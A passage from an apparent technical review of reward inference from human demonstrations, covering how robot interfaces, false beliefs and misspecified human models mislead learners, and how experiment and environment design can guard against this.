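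A learner that expects teaching is also misled more by a demonstrator's false beliefs about the environment. Suppose a visitor who wants coffee and doesn't know about the moving walkway steps up, and the learner assumes the visitor does know about it. A literal learner becomes 69% sure that the visitor wants the sofa. A teaching-aware learner, with α at 2, becomes 85% sure, because under its model an informed coffee-seeker would have taken care to step right. When the visitors are just doing the task, each one moves the teaching-aware learner's log-odds towards the sofa by 1.17 on average, compared with 0.54 for the literal learner. The teaching-aware learner does worse even when all the visitors are trying to teach, with an average shift towards the sofa of 1.59, compared with 0.75.

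A learner could help people teach well instead of assuming that they already do. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler learners may do better if people find them easier to teach. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a learner that corrects a teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it already knows. The paper cites a study in which human teachers taught more informatively when the learner accounted for their possible biases in choosing such corrections. The visitors on the walkway would need a different correction, because they are wrong about the floor.

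## Demonstrating through an unfamiliar robot interface

Someone who has carried coffee all their life may still spill it the first time they carry it with a robot arm. They know the cup, the kitchen and what they want to do, but not how to make the arm do it. A learner that records the arm's movements captures only what the person manages to do with the controls.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, describe the recorded states and actions as

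(s, a) ∼ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here π_H(s) is the action the person intends in state s, ρ is the dynamics, and φₓ is the change that interface x makes to the intended action. A reward learner needs π_H, but its data contain only the output of φₓ. If it treats that output as π_H, its model of the person is wrong, even if the person has no false beliefs about the controls. For example, someone may know which way to twist a joystick but twist it too late.

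### Ways to move the arm

In kinesthetic teaching, the person holds the robot's arm and moves it through the task while its motors cancel out its weight. The person can feel when a joint reaches its limit or the gripper touches something. Because the person is in the camera's view and the robot's controller is not in use, the robot usually has to replay the motion afterwards to produce clean images and a record of commands. The replay follows the recorded positions but not the forces, so in one of Li and colleagues' tasks the robot did not press the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle hard enough. A second replay with a correction worked, but it made the recorded actions jerky.

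Teleoperation means controlling the robot from a distance. Pushing a joystick or a 3D mouse usually sets how fast the gripper moves. The SpaceMouse, a common 3D mouse, is a knob that the user can push, twist and tilt. With a virtual-reality (VR) controller, the gripper copies the movements of the user's hand. When the wrist can't turn any further, the user has to disengage the controls, turn the hand back and re-engage the controls.

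People can also do the task with their own hands while a camera records them. They feel the object normally, but software then has to convert the recorded hand movements into movements of a robot with two parallel fingers. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem.

### Where the distortions come from

Losing the sense of touch makes it hard to judge force. In *HapticWorld* (2026), operators controlled a simulated robot with or without feeling its resistance, and the researchers trained policies for a real robot on each set of demonstrations. Operators who couldn't feel the resistance pressed too hard or too lightly. Success at wiping a whiteboard fell from 19 out of 20 attempts to 5, and at opening a microwave from 19 to 14.

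Delay makes operators pause and correct their movements, because they see an overshoot only after it has happened and must wait for the video to catch up before moving back. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) measured how delay affected the time needed to reach a 2 cm target with a simulated arm. It took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with 800. Once the total delay was below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further helped little.

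A robot's joints also don't match a person's. In the same work, operators took 35.7 seconds to move an object from the floor to a table behind the robot when they used hand controllers to drive every part of it. They took 16.7 seconds when a headset steered the base and head and software controlled the waist. Novices tended to move one part at a time. In *ImMimic* (2025), with two kinds of robotic hand, operators succeeded in at most 30% of attempts at a hammer task because they had to adjust the wrist angle precisely.

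Finally, the operator and the robot may see different things. In another experiment from *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, a block lay outside the robot's view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer arm. When the operators could see the block directly, policies trained on their demonstrations chose the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policies chose it every time. A reward learner that couldn't see the block could mistake a single choice of the left arm for a preference for that arm.

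### What people manage after a little practice

Li and colleagues asked 12 students, half of them experienced in training robots, to practise with each interface until they felt confident. The students needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching than with teleoperation (p = 0.038), and found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding. But kinesthetic teaching was the most physically tiring, and most of the students would have chosen teleoperation for collecting a large dataset.

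The researchers trained policies on data from a different demonstrator, who had practised equally with all three interfaces and gave 100 demonstrations per task with each. Kinesthetic data produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing the sanitiser pump. Using one demonstrator controls for differences between people, but it gives little evidence about beginners. The six inexperienced students were the most like newcomers to a designed environment, but the researchers left them out when analysing the quality of the students' data because their demonstrations were too noisy and varied too much from person to person.

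*Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026) compared a VR controller with a SpaceMouse. The 25 participants, most of whom had little or no experience with robots, trained for up to three minutes by stacking three cubes, then had a minute to explore each task. On two tasks that people could do slowly, success rates did not differ significantly between the devices. On tasks that required one quick movement, participants did better with VR. They flipped an object in a pan in 31.2% of attempts with VR and never with the SpaceMouse, which smooths out the sudden flick the task needs. They pulled a sheet of paper from under a bottle in 50.9% of attempts with VR and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse. Everyone used VR first, so by the time they used the SpaceMouse they had practised the tasks but may also have been tired.

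In Vanc, Behrens and colleagues' *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), eight people gave 168 demonstrations of three tasks by guiding the robot's arm, using a joystick or making hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The robot then replayed each demonstration at least three times, except a few that were unsafe to repeat. The table shows how often the replays succeeded and how long the demonstrations took on average.

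| Task | Guiding the arm | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

The differences in success are small for a sample of eight people, but the differences in time are large. Wrapping the cable took nearly three times as long with the joystick as by hand, although the success rates were only five percentage points apart. The joystick made people split a movement into separate shifts and turns, so their paths came out in segments.

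Results can also depend heavily on who gives the demonstrations. In Akash, Nag and colleagues' *Hand2Robot* (2026), three adults aged 28 to 85 practised for 15 minutes with each of two unfamiliar controllers, a SpaceMouse and a VR controller, and with a system that records the bare hand. They then used each method to give 20 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. The researchers trained a separate policy for each person and method and ran it 30 times. The average success rate was 86.7% for the bare hand, 45.6% for the SpaceMouse and 12.2% for the VR controller. Success rates varied little between people for the bare hand but widely for both controllers.

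Everyone used the bare hand last, after practising the task twice, which gave it an advantage. VR performed worst here, although it had beaten the SpaceMouse in Zhou and colleagues' study. The two studies used different tasks, and one measured people's own success while the other measured policies trained on their data. Probably neither device is better in general. Fifteen minutes is also very little practice. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* describes six operators who went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks.

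What the operator sees on screen also matters. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices use a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. One group saw the hand as it was, and the others saw dots at its joints and fingertips. After at least ten minutes of practice and 20 successes, each person made 100 attempts. The group without dots succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts. A group that saw the thumb and index finger dots highlighted succeeded in 441, and a group that saw every dot highlighted succeeded in 352. The highlighted dots also brightened near the mug, so the improvement may not come only from a clearer view.

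Even so, the best group's demonstrations were not always the best training data. When a policy observed the scene as a point cloud, their data gave the lowest success rate of the three novice groups, 46.3% within 400 time steps. When it observed the positions of the dots and two points on the mug, their data gave the highest, 57.3%. A demonstration's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the policy can observe what guided the operator.

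Some bad results with teleoperation have causes other than the loss of touch. In Shen, Luo and colleagues' *FOMI* (2026), three novices teleoperated a robot through four delicate tasks. They completed 34% of their attempts with VR controllers, 54% with a small replica arm that the robot copied, and 76% with scissor-like handles. None of these devices transmitted the forces on the object during teleoperation. The researchers attribute the handles' higher rate to the match between their opening and the gripper's. When the same people used the handles directly on objects, without a robot, they could feel the forces and completed 87%.

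### Failing at a task and misrepresenting a goal

Demonstrations can reflect what people want even when their success rate is low. Vanc and colleagues found that most failed replays came from slipping grasps, poor alignment or missing final steps, and few from misunderstanding the goal. If such errors vary randomly in direction, a learner can average them out with enough data. A person who always succeeds can mislead the learner more if the interface biases every demonstration in the same direction.

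Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, analyse this problem for reward inference. They define a person's choice set as all the demonstrations that person is able to give. The Boltzmann rule compares a demonstration with its alternatives, so the learner needs an assumption about which alternatives the person had. Most reward learners assume the person could have demonstrated anything the robot can physically do.

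Suppose a person wants to keep the coffee in the cup but can't spill less than 75% of it with this joystick. The learner considers it equally likely that spilling the whole cup lowers the person's reward by 4 or raises it by 4, with smaller spills changing the reward in proportion. β is 1, and the person spills 75% three times in a row.

| What the learner thinks the person can do | Belief that they want to spill, after one demonstration | After three |
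|---|---|---|
| Spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Spill 75 or 100% | 27% | 5% |
| Spill exactly 75% | 50% | 50% |

The first learner concludes that the person passed up three better ways to save the coffee. The second has the true choice set, so it concludes that the person did as well as they could. The third assumes the person had no choice, so it learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern holds in general for a person who always picks the best available option. In the worst case, a learner that overestimates the choice set becomes certain of a wrong reward, while one that underestimates it keeps its initial belief.

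The learner can't wait for people to reveal their limits, because people avoid their own worst options. If someone can only tilt the cup or turn it right over, and β is 5 on a scale where those outcomes are worth 1 and 0, the chance that they turn it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the learner generate alternatives that the person could probably have produced, such as noisier versions of the same movement or ones that need fewer or steadier joystick commands. If these spill more coffee, the learner infers that the person was trying not to spill it.

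The researchers tested this with ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. They deliberately made the controls difficult. For example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup in one task, and another task had added noise. A standard Bayesian learner learned to repeat the flawed demonstrations, while the new method inferred rewards that were closer to the true ones and led to better behaviour. The study is direct evidence from real people that an interface can corrupt an inferred reward, but it does not show how large the effect is with ordinary controls.

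### Reading preferences into pauses and detours

The interface comparisons described above measure how well people perform, replay their demonstrations or train policies to copy their actions, but none infers a reward. The safest finding to apply to reward inference is that recordings contain pauses, detours and corrections even when the task succeeds. Policies copy some of these faithfully. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, policies kept about 90% of the extra distance in demonstrations with detours, but only 45% of the extra jerkiness.

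A reward learner might do more than copy a detour, because it infers a preference that would explain it. Suppose the cup has to travel 40 cm to the right and 30 cm forward, and a laptop lies under the direct path. A novice who moves along one axis at a time covers 70 cm instead of 50 and happens to miss the laptop. Say each 10 cm lowers the reward by 1, and the learner starts with even odds on whether passing over the laptop lowers it by 3 or not at all. With β at 1, one such detour raises the probability it assigns to the person minding to 86%, and three raise it to more than 99%. A robot with the inferred reward would avoid laptops everywhere, instead of just repeating the detour on this table as a copied policy would.

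A simple check would be to move the laptop away. If the person still takes the same route, the laptop was not the reason. The learner could also ask the person to demonstrate the same task by guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) and see whether the detour disappears, though this method introduces its own distortions.

If the reward function scores only the shape of a path, pausing to let the video catch up does no harm. If it includes time or speed, the learner could wrongly infer caution from a wait near a person, or a lack of interest in the goal from a slow approach.

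Movements that people avoid are harder to detect. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants called rotation with the SpaceMouse "very unpredictable". If people respond by rotating the gripper less, a learner might infer that they like to keep objects level. But the researchers did not record the arm's paths, so we don't know whether this happened. Discarding failed attempts, as many researchers do, could make the problem worse. If attempts with a lot of rotation fail more often, the remaining data will contain less rotation than people tried to show.

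Recording the bare hand avoids the robot's controls, but converting the hand's movement into robot motion can lose information. Akash and colleagues' software discards the hand's movement before its final alignment with the object and replaces it with a straight approach. This removes hesitation that would be useless to a robot, but it would also remove a deliberate swing around the laptop.

Some researchers infer rewards from people who guide a robot arm by hand. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants practised guiding the arm and then taught it to carry a mug. The researchers told them what the robot should care about, such as staying away from electronics, and asked them to focus only on what it did not understand. The demonstrations were meant to teach, so any exaggerated movements could come from the teaching as well as from the interface.

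### Measuring quality and giving feedback

Researchers who want better demonstrations need a way to score them. One common measure is consistency. For each recorded action, Li and colleagues find the K moments when the arm was in the most similar position and compute

action variance = average of (action − mean action at those K moments)²

A low value means that the demonstrator acted similarly whenever the arm was in a similar position. By this measure, kinesthetic data were the most consistent for the drawer and the glass. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much each person's path length and jerkiness varied between successes, relative to that person's average. The novice who always moves right and then forward would score very well on consistency, even if those movements don't accurately reflect the novice's goals.

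Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, turn such measures into advice. After each demonstration, their system checks how jerky the motion was, how long the robot stood still, how often the gripper opened and closed, and how often commands came close to their limits. One AI model tracks the task's progress on video, and another writes suggestions for the next attempt. On 100 recorded demonstrations, the system caught 24 of the 28 that experts had judged failures and wrongly flagged two others. The advice took 43 seconds to arrive, or about 20 if the analysis started during the demonstration, compared with 15 seconds for a human reviewer.

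Three novices then controlled a humanoid robot through a VR headset. Each made 30 attempts at a task that involved passing an object from one robot hand to the other.

| Operator | Feedback on this task | Success | Errors per attempt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 67% | 2.0 | 45 s |
| 2 | No | 53% | 2.9 | 72 s |
| 3 | Yes | 87% | 1.4 | 51 s |

Only one person received feedback on this task, so the difference may be due to the person rather than the feedback, and Hand2Robot suggests that differences between people can be large. The scoring also favours the feedback, because an attempt counted as a success if it had three errors or fewer, and the same system that detected the errors had told the operator how to avoid them. The researchers call the study exploratory and did not test whether the data trained better policies.

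Feedback of this kind could also hide the preferences a reward learner is meant to infer. The system's thresholds come from expert demonstrations, which makes sense when everyone agrees how to do the task. But if a person deliberately slows down near a child or takes the long way round a laptop, advice to move more like an expert would remove the evidence of that preference. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends accepting demonstrations based partly on how direct and quick they are, but makes an exception for movements that gather information, such as leaning over to look. A reward learner would need a similar exception for movements that express a preference, but there is no way to tell in advance which movements those are.

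It may be safer to tell people what the robot can do and let them choose how to move. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) does this for people who demonstrate with a hand-mounted device and no robot, by telling them whether a real robot could carry out their motion. This feedback still changes the demonstrations. Someone who slows down because the robot could not keep up still wants the task done quickly, so the learner would need a record of the feedback as well as the movement.

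## When a familiar environment is worth more than an informative one

People with different wants often act alike in their own kitchens, so a demonstration there may reveal little, but the learner has a fair chance of interpreting it correctly. A designed environment should reveal more, but it also leaves more room for misinterpretation. Comparing the two requires separating the information the learner is expected to gain from what it actually learns.

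Statisticians call the first quantity the expected information gain:

expected gain = H(R) − average of H(R | behaviour)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A learner that considers two reward functions equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and a learner that is certain has none. The average runs over the behaviour that the human model predicts. The realised gain runs over what people actually do:

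realised gain = average of log₂( belief in the true reward afterwards / belief beforehand )

If the learner's model of the human is right, the predicted and realised gains are equal. If it is wrong, the realised gain can be negative, meaning the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstration. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that a wrong model does damage twice, because the learner uses it both to choose the data and to interpret them.

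### One choice in two environments

Suppose the learner considers two reward functions equally likely and sees the person make one choice. In a familiar environment, the choice matches the person's true reward 75% of the time, and the learner knows this. Both gains are then 1 − H(0.75), or 0.19 bits.

In a designed environment, the learner assumes that the choice will match 99% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.92 bits. But some people misunderstand the environment, and the real figure is 70%. A learner that knew this would gain 0.12 bits, which is already less than the familiar environment offers. A learner that uses the 99% figure gets

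0.7 × log₂(0.99/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.01/0.5) = −1.00 bits

The learner gains almost one bit from each correct choice but loses 5.6 bits from each mistake. The geometric mean of the probability it assigns to the true reward falls from 50% to 25%.

| How often the choice really matches | Gain if the learner knows this | Gain if the learner assumes 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
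| 80% | 0.28 | −0.34 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −1.00 |

With the 99% assumption, the designed environment beats the familiar one only if people actually choose correctly at least 88% of the time. Below 85%, a demonstration in the designed environment is worse than no demonstration.

The more reliable a learner assumes people's choices are, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate. A learner that assumes 75% of choices are correct still gains on average if fewer than 37% are mistaken. One that assumes 99% are correct can tolerate mistakes in 15% of choices. In the hall with two locking doors, the learner assumes 99.99%, so it loses on average if more than about one visitor in 13 picks the wrong door.

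### Why a design algorithm finds the bad cases

An algorithm that picks the environment with the highest expected gain also tends to pick the one whose gain it has most overestimated. In a simple example, people's choices match their true reward 75% of the time in each of five environments. The algorithm estimates these rates as 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, which are correct on average. If it picked an environment at random, it would gain 0.08 bits on average. Instead it picks the last one, where it expects to gain 0.71 bits but loses 0.14. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

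The errors are also likely to be larger in the environments that look most informative. After a learner has observed people in ordinary environments, most of the remaining reward hypotheses predict the same behaviour there. To separate them, the algorithm needs environments with dynamics under which the human model predicts sharply different behaviour, and it may have no data on how people act under those dynamics. Choosing environments by maximin regret carries a similar risk, since that formula also assumes the human model is correct.

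### Adaptive experiments with a wrong model

Statisticians have studied this problem in adaptive experiments, where an algorithm picks each measurement for the information it should provide. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated an experimenter who fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Measuring at the two ends of the range gives the most information about a line, but a line through the ends of a curve can be far off in the middle. Measuring at random points led to better predictions across the range than measuring at the informative points. When the experimenter fitted the right kind of curve, the informative points gave good predictions sooner than random ones.

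In this example, the algorithm's plan doesn't depend on the results, so it would keep measuring in the same places however badly the line fitted. Most reward learning is different, because each demonstration affects the choice of the next environment. But Sloman and colleagues found the same harm in a simulation of preference learning, where earlier answers also affect later questions.

The learner could offer gambles from a set of 200, each with a chance of winning some money and otherwise losing some, and the chooser accepted or declined each offer. The learner assumed that choosers maximise expected utility, but the simulated choosers followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's risky choices better. After 100 offers, a learner that selected informative gambles predicted choices across the whole set less well than one that selected gambles at random.

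Assuming noisier behaviour reduced the harm in both simulations. In the straight-line simulation, Sloman and colleagues also kept the original measurement plan and changed only the assumed noise, and the improvement was nearly as large. Most of the benefit therefore came from more cautious interpretation rather than a better choice of measurements. This agrees with the advice to err towards a low β, although a low β doesn't correct mistakes that people share.

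Tang and colleagues divide the learner's prediction error into parts. Let B be the gap between the truth and the best prediction the model could ever make, and E the further gap between that prediction and the learner's own. Averaged over the situations where the learner will use what it has learned,

total error = average of B² + average of E² + 2 × average of B × E

More data cannot reduce B, but well-chosen data can reduce E or make E partly cancel B. Their selection rule therefore multiplies the expected information gain by two scores. The first is higher for measurements that resemble the situations of later use, and the second is higher for measurements where B and E are likely to offset each other.

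This rule made the best predictions in three simulated tasks: fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and choosing when to take blood samples. But in the last two, it chose the least representative measurements of any method, so representativeness alone can't explain its success. The idea still gives a second reason to favour familiar environments in reward learning. A household robot will mostly work in ordinary kitchens, so a demonstration in one tests the reward where the robot will use it.

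Other methods change how the learner updates its beliefs. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) replaces the usual likelihood with a loss function that can give less weight to surprising observations, and uses it both to choose measurements and to interpret them. In one simulation, an algorithm searched for two objects by measuring their signals at different points. When some readings were corrupted, the new algorithm found both objects and the standard one did not.

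The method handles outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, but a misunderstanding of the environment may not produce outliers. If a learner assigns equal probability to coffee and the sofa as goals, it also assigns equal probability to each door in the hall, so someone who wants coffee but takes the wrong door doesn't look like an outlier.

A more pessimistic approach comes from Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*. They treat design as a game against an opponent who can distort the model's predictions, within a fixed budget, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. Against this opponent, the best way to update beliefs is

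new belief ∝ old belief × P(behaviour | R)^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 this is Bayes' rule, and near 0 the learner almost ignores the data. In the designed environment with the 99% assumption, an α of about 0.18 would bring the learner's confidence after one choice down to the correct 70%. But the learner has to set α before it sees any data. If it set α at 0.5, it would be 91% confident and would still lose 0.13 bits on average.

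Abdulsamad and colleagues also derive a robust version of the expected gain. For the two environments above, with α at 0.5, it is 0.74 bits in the designed environment and 0.10 in the familiar one. The ranking stays the same for any α, because the formula treats the model as equally unreliable in both. The learner would choose the familiar environment only if it had reason to trust its model less in the designed one. On the hidden walkway, a low α, like a low β, slows the learner's progress towards the wrong answer but doesn't stop it.

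### Designing for the way people really move

Several researchers have designed environments that account for human limits and tested them on people. They mostly study simpler problems than reward inference, such as working out which of two places someone is heading for.

Goal recognition design is the problem of changing an environment so that an observer can tell sooner what someone is trying to reach. The usual measure is worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps a person can take before their goal becomes clear. In the nine-square room this number is zero, because a person who makes no mistakes immediately goes up for the coffee or right for the sofa. Most methods assume that people make no mistakes.

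Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, replaced that assumption with a model learned from data. They had 200 online workers each play 15 games of walking to a goal in a six-by-six grid with obstacles, and trained a neural network on moves by 160 of them. For 20 workers left out of training, the network predicted 84% of moves correctly, compared with 71% for a model that takes a shortest path. Some of this difference may not reflect human error, because many grids have several shortest paths and the shortest-path model is marked wrong when a person takes a different one.

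The researchers then made up to 20 changes to each of 30 new grids by adding or removing obstacles. They designed one version of each grid using the neural network's predictions of people's moves, and another by assuming that people take the shortest path. A new group of 200 workers each saw one version of every grid and walked to assigned goals. In the grids designed with the neural network, people with different goals shared the fewest moves, and an inference algorithm identified their goals best.

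This is unusually direct evidence that a realistic human model can improve the design of an environment for real people. However, the inference algorithm used the learned model for every version of the grids, so the experiment doesn't measure the most harmful combination in the 99% example, where the learner uses the wrong model both to design the environment and to interpret the demonstrations. The grids were also new only in layout. Obstacles only blocked the way, so there was little for people to misunderstand.

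In *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Tung, Roncone and colleagues (2024) rearranged a table where a person and a robot arm sorted cubes, and used a headset to show the person virtual barriers between the cubes. Their program searched for layouts in which the intended cube would be much more probable than any other, given the person's natural reach.

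Twelve people each made eight reaches in each of four layouts. When the robot had seen less than half of a reach, it predicted the intended cube significantly better in the layout with both rearranged cubes and barriers than in the original. With both changes, it reached about 90% accuracy using half of the training data, and the total variance of people's hand positions was 61% lower than in the original. In a separate study, 20 people played a one-person version of *Overcooked*, and the layout designed to reveal their goals again did as well as or better than the alternatives at most points along their paths.

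The barriers in these layouts leave people fewer ways to reach for the same cube, so their movements vary less whether or not they plan well. The hall, by contrast, relies on people knowing how much they would lose by choosing the wrong door. Tung and colleagues also fitted their prediction models to people's real movements in each layout. Their predictions were worse in every layout when they instead assumed that people were reaching for the nearest cube. They did not measure whether the more complex layouts were mentally tiring, and suggest this as a question for later work.

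The clearest warning about designing for the wrong kind of person comes from work on steering people rather than learning from them. In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) study a designer who adds rewards to an environment to influence what someone does there. They prove that if the designer assumes a full planner and the person is short-sighted, the designer's payoff can be an arbitrarily small fraction of what they would have got with the right model. At the fork with a near goal and a far one, for instance, a designer might spend the whole budget on a bonus six steps away, which a person who looks four steps ahead would never take into account.

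An experiment with 300 online workers tested designs for short-sighted people. The workers played games on a ten-by-ten grid and could see rewards only one, two or three steps away. Modified rewards raised the average payoff by 142.9 points at a cost of 73.7. Messages offering a bonus for a particular move raised it by 119.2 points at a cost of 50.3. In the unmodified games, the short-sighted model matched 54% of people's moves and the full-planning model matched 33%.

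A model that failed to predict almost half of people's moves was thus accurate enough to steer them. Inferring a reward requires a more accurate model, because the learner treats every move as evidence, including moves its model can't explain. The workers were also short-sighted because Yu and Ho had restricted their view, so the researchers knew exactly how limited it was. Someone designing for visitors to an unfamiliar building would have to guess how far ahead those visitors plan.

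### Questions that only look easy

A robot can also learn from people's choices between two possible movements. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, when any preferred speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. A common method, volume removal, selects the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most hypotheses. That question may be whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An answer would halve the possibilities, but nobody can give one reliably. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that offering two identical movements is an optimal question by this method's standard.

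Their alternative uses the expected information gain, written in another form:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | R)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's uncertainty about their answer, given what they want. A good question has a high first term and a low second one, so the robot can't predict the answer but the person can easily give it.

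Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the preferred speed, and β is 1. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second then has an expected gain of about 0.007 bits, while asking about 2 and 8 gives about 0.76 bits. In simulations, choosing questions by expected information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. People also found these questions easier to answer, both for simulated tasks and for a real robot.

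The second term comes from the human model, which can be wrong about designed environments. The formula treats the hall as an extremely easy question, even though someone who doesn't know where the doors lead wouldn't find it easy. The formula would work with a more accurate human model. If the learner in the earlier example knew that people choose correctly only 70% of the time in the designed environment, it would give that environment 0.12 bits and pick the familiar one. Bıyık and colleagues also let the designer subtract a penalty from each question's value, such as one for the time it takes to answer. A penalty for unfamiliarity could steer the learner away from strange environments, but it wouldn't correct how the learner interprets demonstrations given there.

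### When only a strange environment will do

Familiar environments often provide no information about the rewards in question, although the argument for using them assumes that they provide some. For example, someone who likes only coffee and someone who likes coffee or the window take the same steps in the ordinary room, so demonstrations there provide no information for telling them apart.

Repetition can make up for weak evidence, but it cannot fill a gap of this kind, as Larian and colleagues proved. If people's mistakes are independent, five choices in the 75% environment together provide about 0.61 bits, far more than the 0.12 bits from one choice in the designed environment, where people are right 70% of the time. If the familiar environment provides no information, however, the designed one is better. A learner that knows the 70% figure will typically need about nine choices there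 to become 95% sure of the right answer.

A learner that assumes the demonstrator chooses correctly 99% of the time will also find the right reward eventually, since most choices still support it. After nine choices, though, there is about a 10% chance that the learner favours the wrong reward at odds of at least 99 to 1. If most choices support the wrong reward, as on the walkway, this learner would be better off with an environment that leaves it uncertain.

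Designers don't always need to know everything about a demonstrator's reward. Two drivers may differ only in whether they would hit a parked car to avoid a dog, and drive identically until a dog runs into the road. If a robot will only park cars in an empty garage, its designers don't need to find out which reward a driver has, because both lead to the same actions there. The difference matters for a robot that will drive through towns, and its designers may have to put people in a simulator and stage an emergency that most of them have never faced.

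An environment can also be new to the learner but familiar to the person. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that different cars, locations or times of day count as different environments, and their framework allows the set of available environments to change each round. A learner could therefore start with places the person knows well and add stranger ones only to test hypotheses that the familiar places can't separate. For example, an out-of-order notice on a coffee machine would reveal what someone likes besides coffee as well as a moving walkway would, and nearly everyone understands the notice.

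## Correcting the learner's model or preparing the demonstrator

When an unfamiliar environment is necessary, a designer can still reduce the mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner's model of them. The designer can measure the errors people make and adjust the model to account for them, or change the demonstrator's understanding through practice, instructions or a display of what the learner has concluded.

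### Learning how people plan

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the human model from data instead of choosing one. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they describe a person as a reward function R plus a planner D, which here also takes the environment w as an input:

π = D(w, R)

Inverse soft Q-learning learns only the person's beliefs about the dynamics, whereas this approach tries to learn the whole planner. A neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm stands in for D. Training can adjust either the network's weights or the reward it receives as input, which allows a two-stage method:

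1. In tasks where the reward is known, adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies.
2. In the other tasks, keep the network fixed and adjust the reward until the network's output matches the demonstrator's policy.

A second algorithm needs no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. Without the initial training, planning with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, about as much as planning with a random reward function would, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

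The demonstrators were all simulated on 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident about whether their steps would go where they aimed. Each kind also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 policies, and the two-stage method also received the reward for 7,000 of them.

| Human model | Average share of the maximum reward |
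|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned without known rewards | 86% |
| Learned from known rewards | 90% |

The overconfident demonstrators most resemble people who misunderstand an environment, and the two-stage method did less well with them. When they acted without noise, it earned 82%, compared with 88% for a learner that assumed they were optimal. With noise, it earned 79%, compared with 84% for the Boltzmann assumption. The network also planned imperfectly. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner earned 98% and the learned one earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

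Supervised Reward Inference avoids the loss by leaving out the planner. Schwarzer and colleagues train one part of a network to condense a set of demonstrations into a summary ψ, and another part to predict the reward in any state s from ψ. Training minimises

average of ( predicted reward(s, ψ) − true reward(s) )²

over many tasks with known rewards. On the same grids, this did at least as well as the two-stage method for every kind of demonstrator. It also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, although the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Even demonstrators who always reached for the wrong place caused little trouble, as long as the wrong place depended predictably on the right one.

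The method needs a lot of data, however. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. For a simple reaching task, 80 tasks with 1,000 labelled states each were enough to close 79% of the distance, but those tasks still required 8,000 demonstrations. Collecting this much data is easy in simulation but very expensive with people.

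Known rewards are also hard to obtain, because researchers rarely know exactly what someone wants. In an interview with Shah, Filan (2020) suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility. But people's choices about risk often depart from expected utility, so this approach assumes people lack a bias that the learner might need to measure.

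### When the bias changes with the environment

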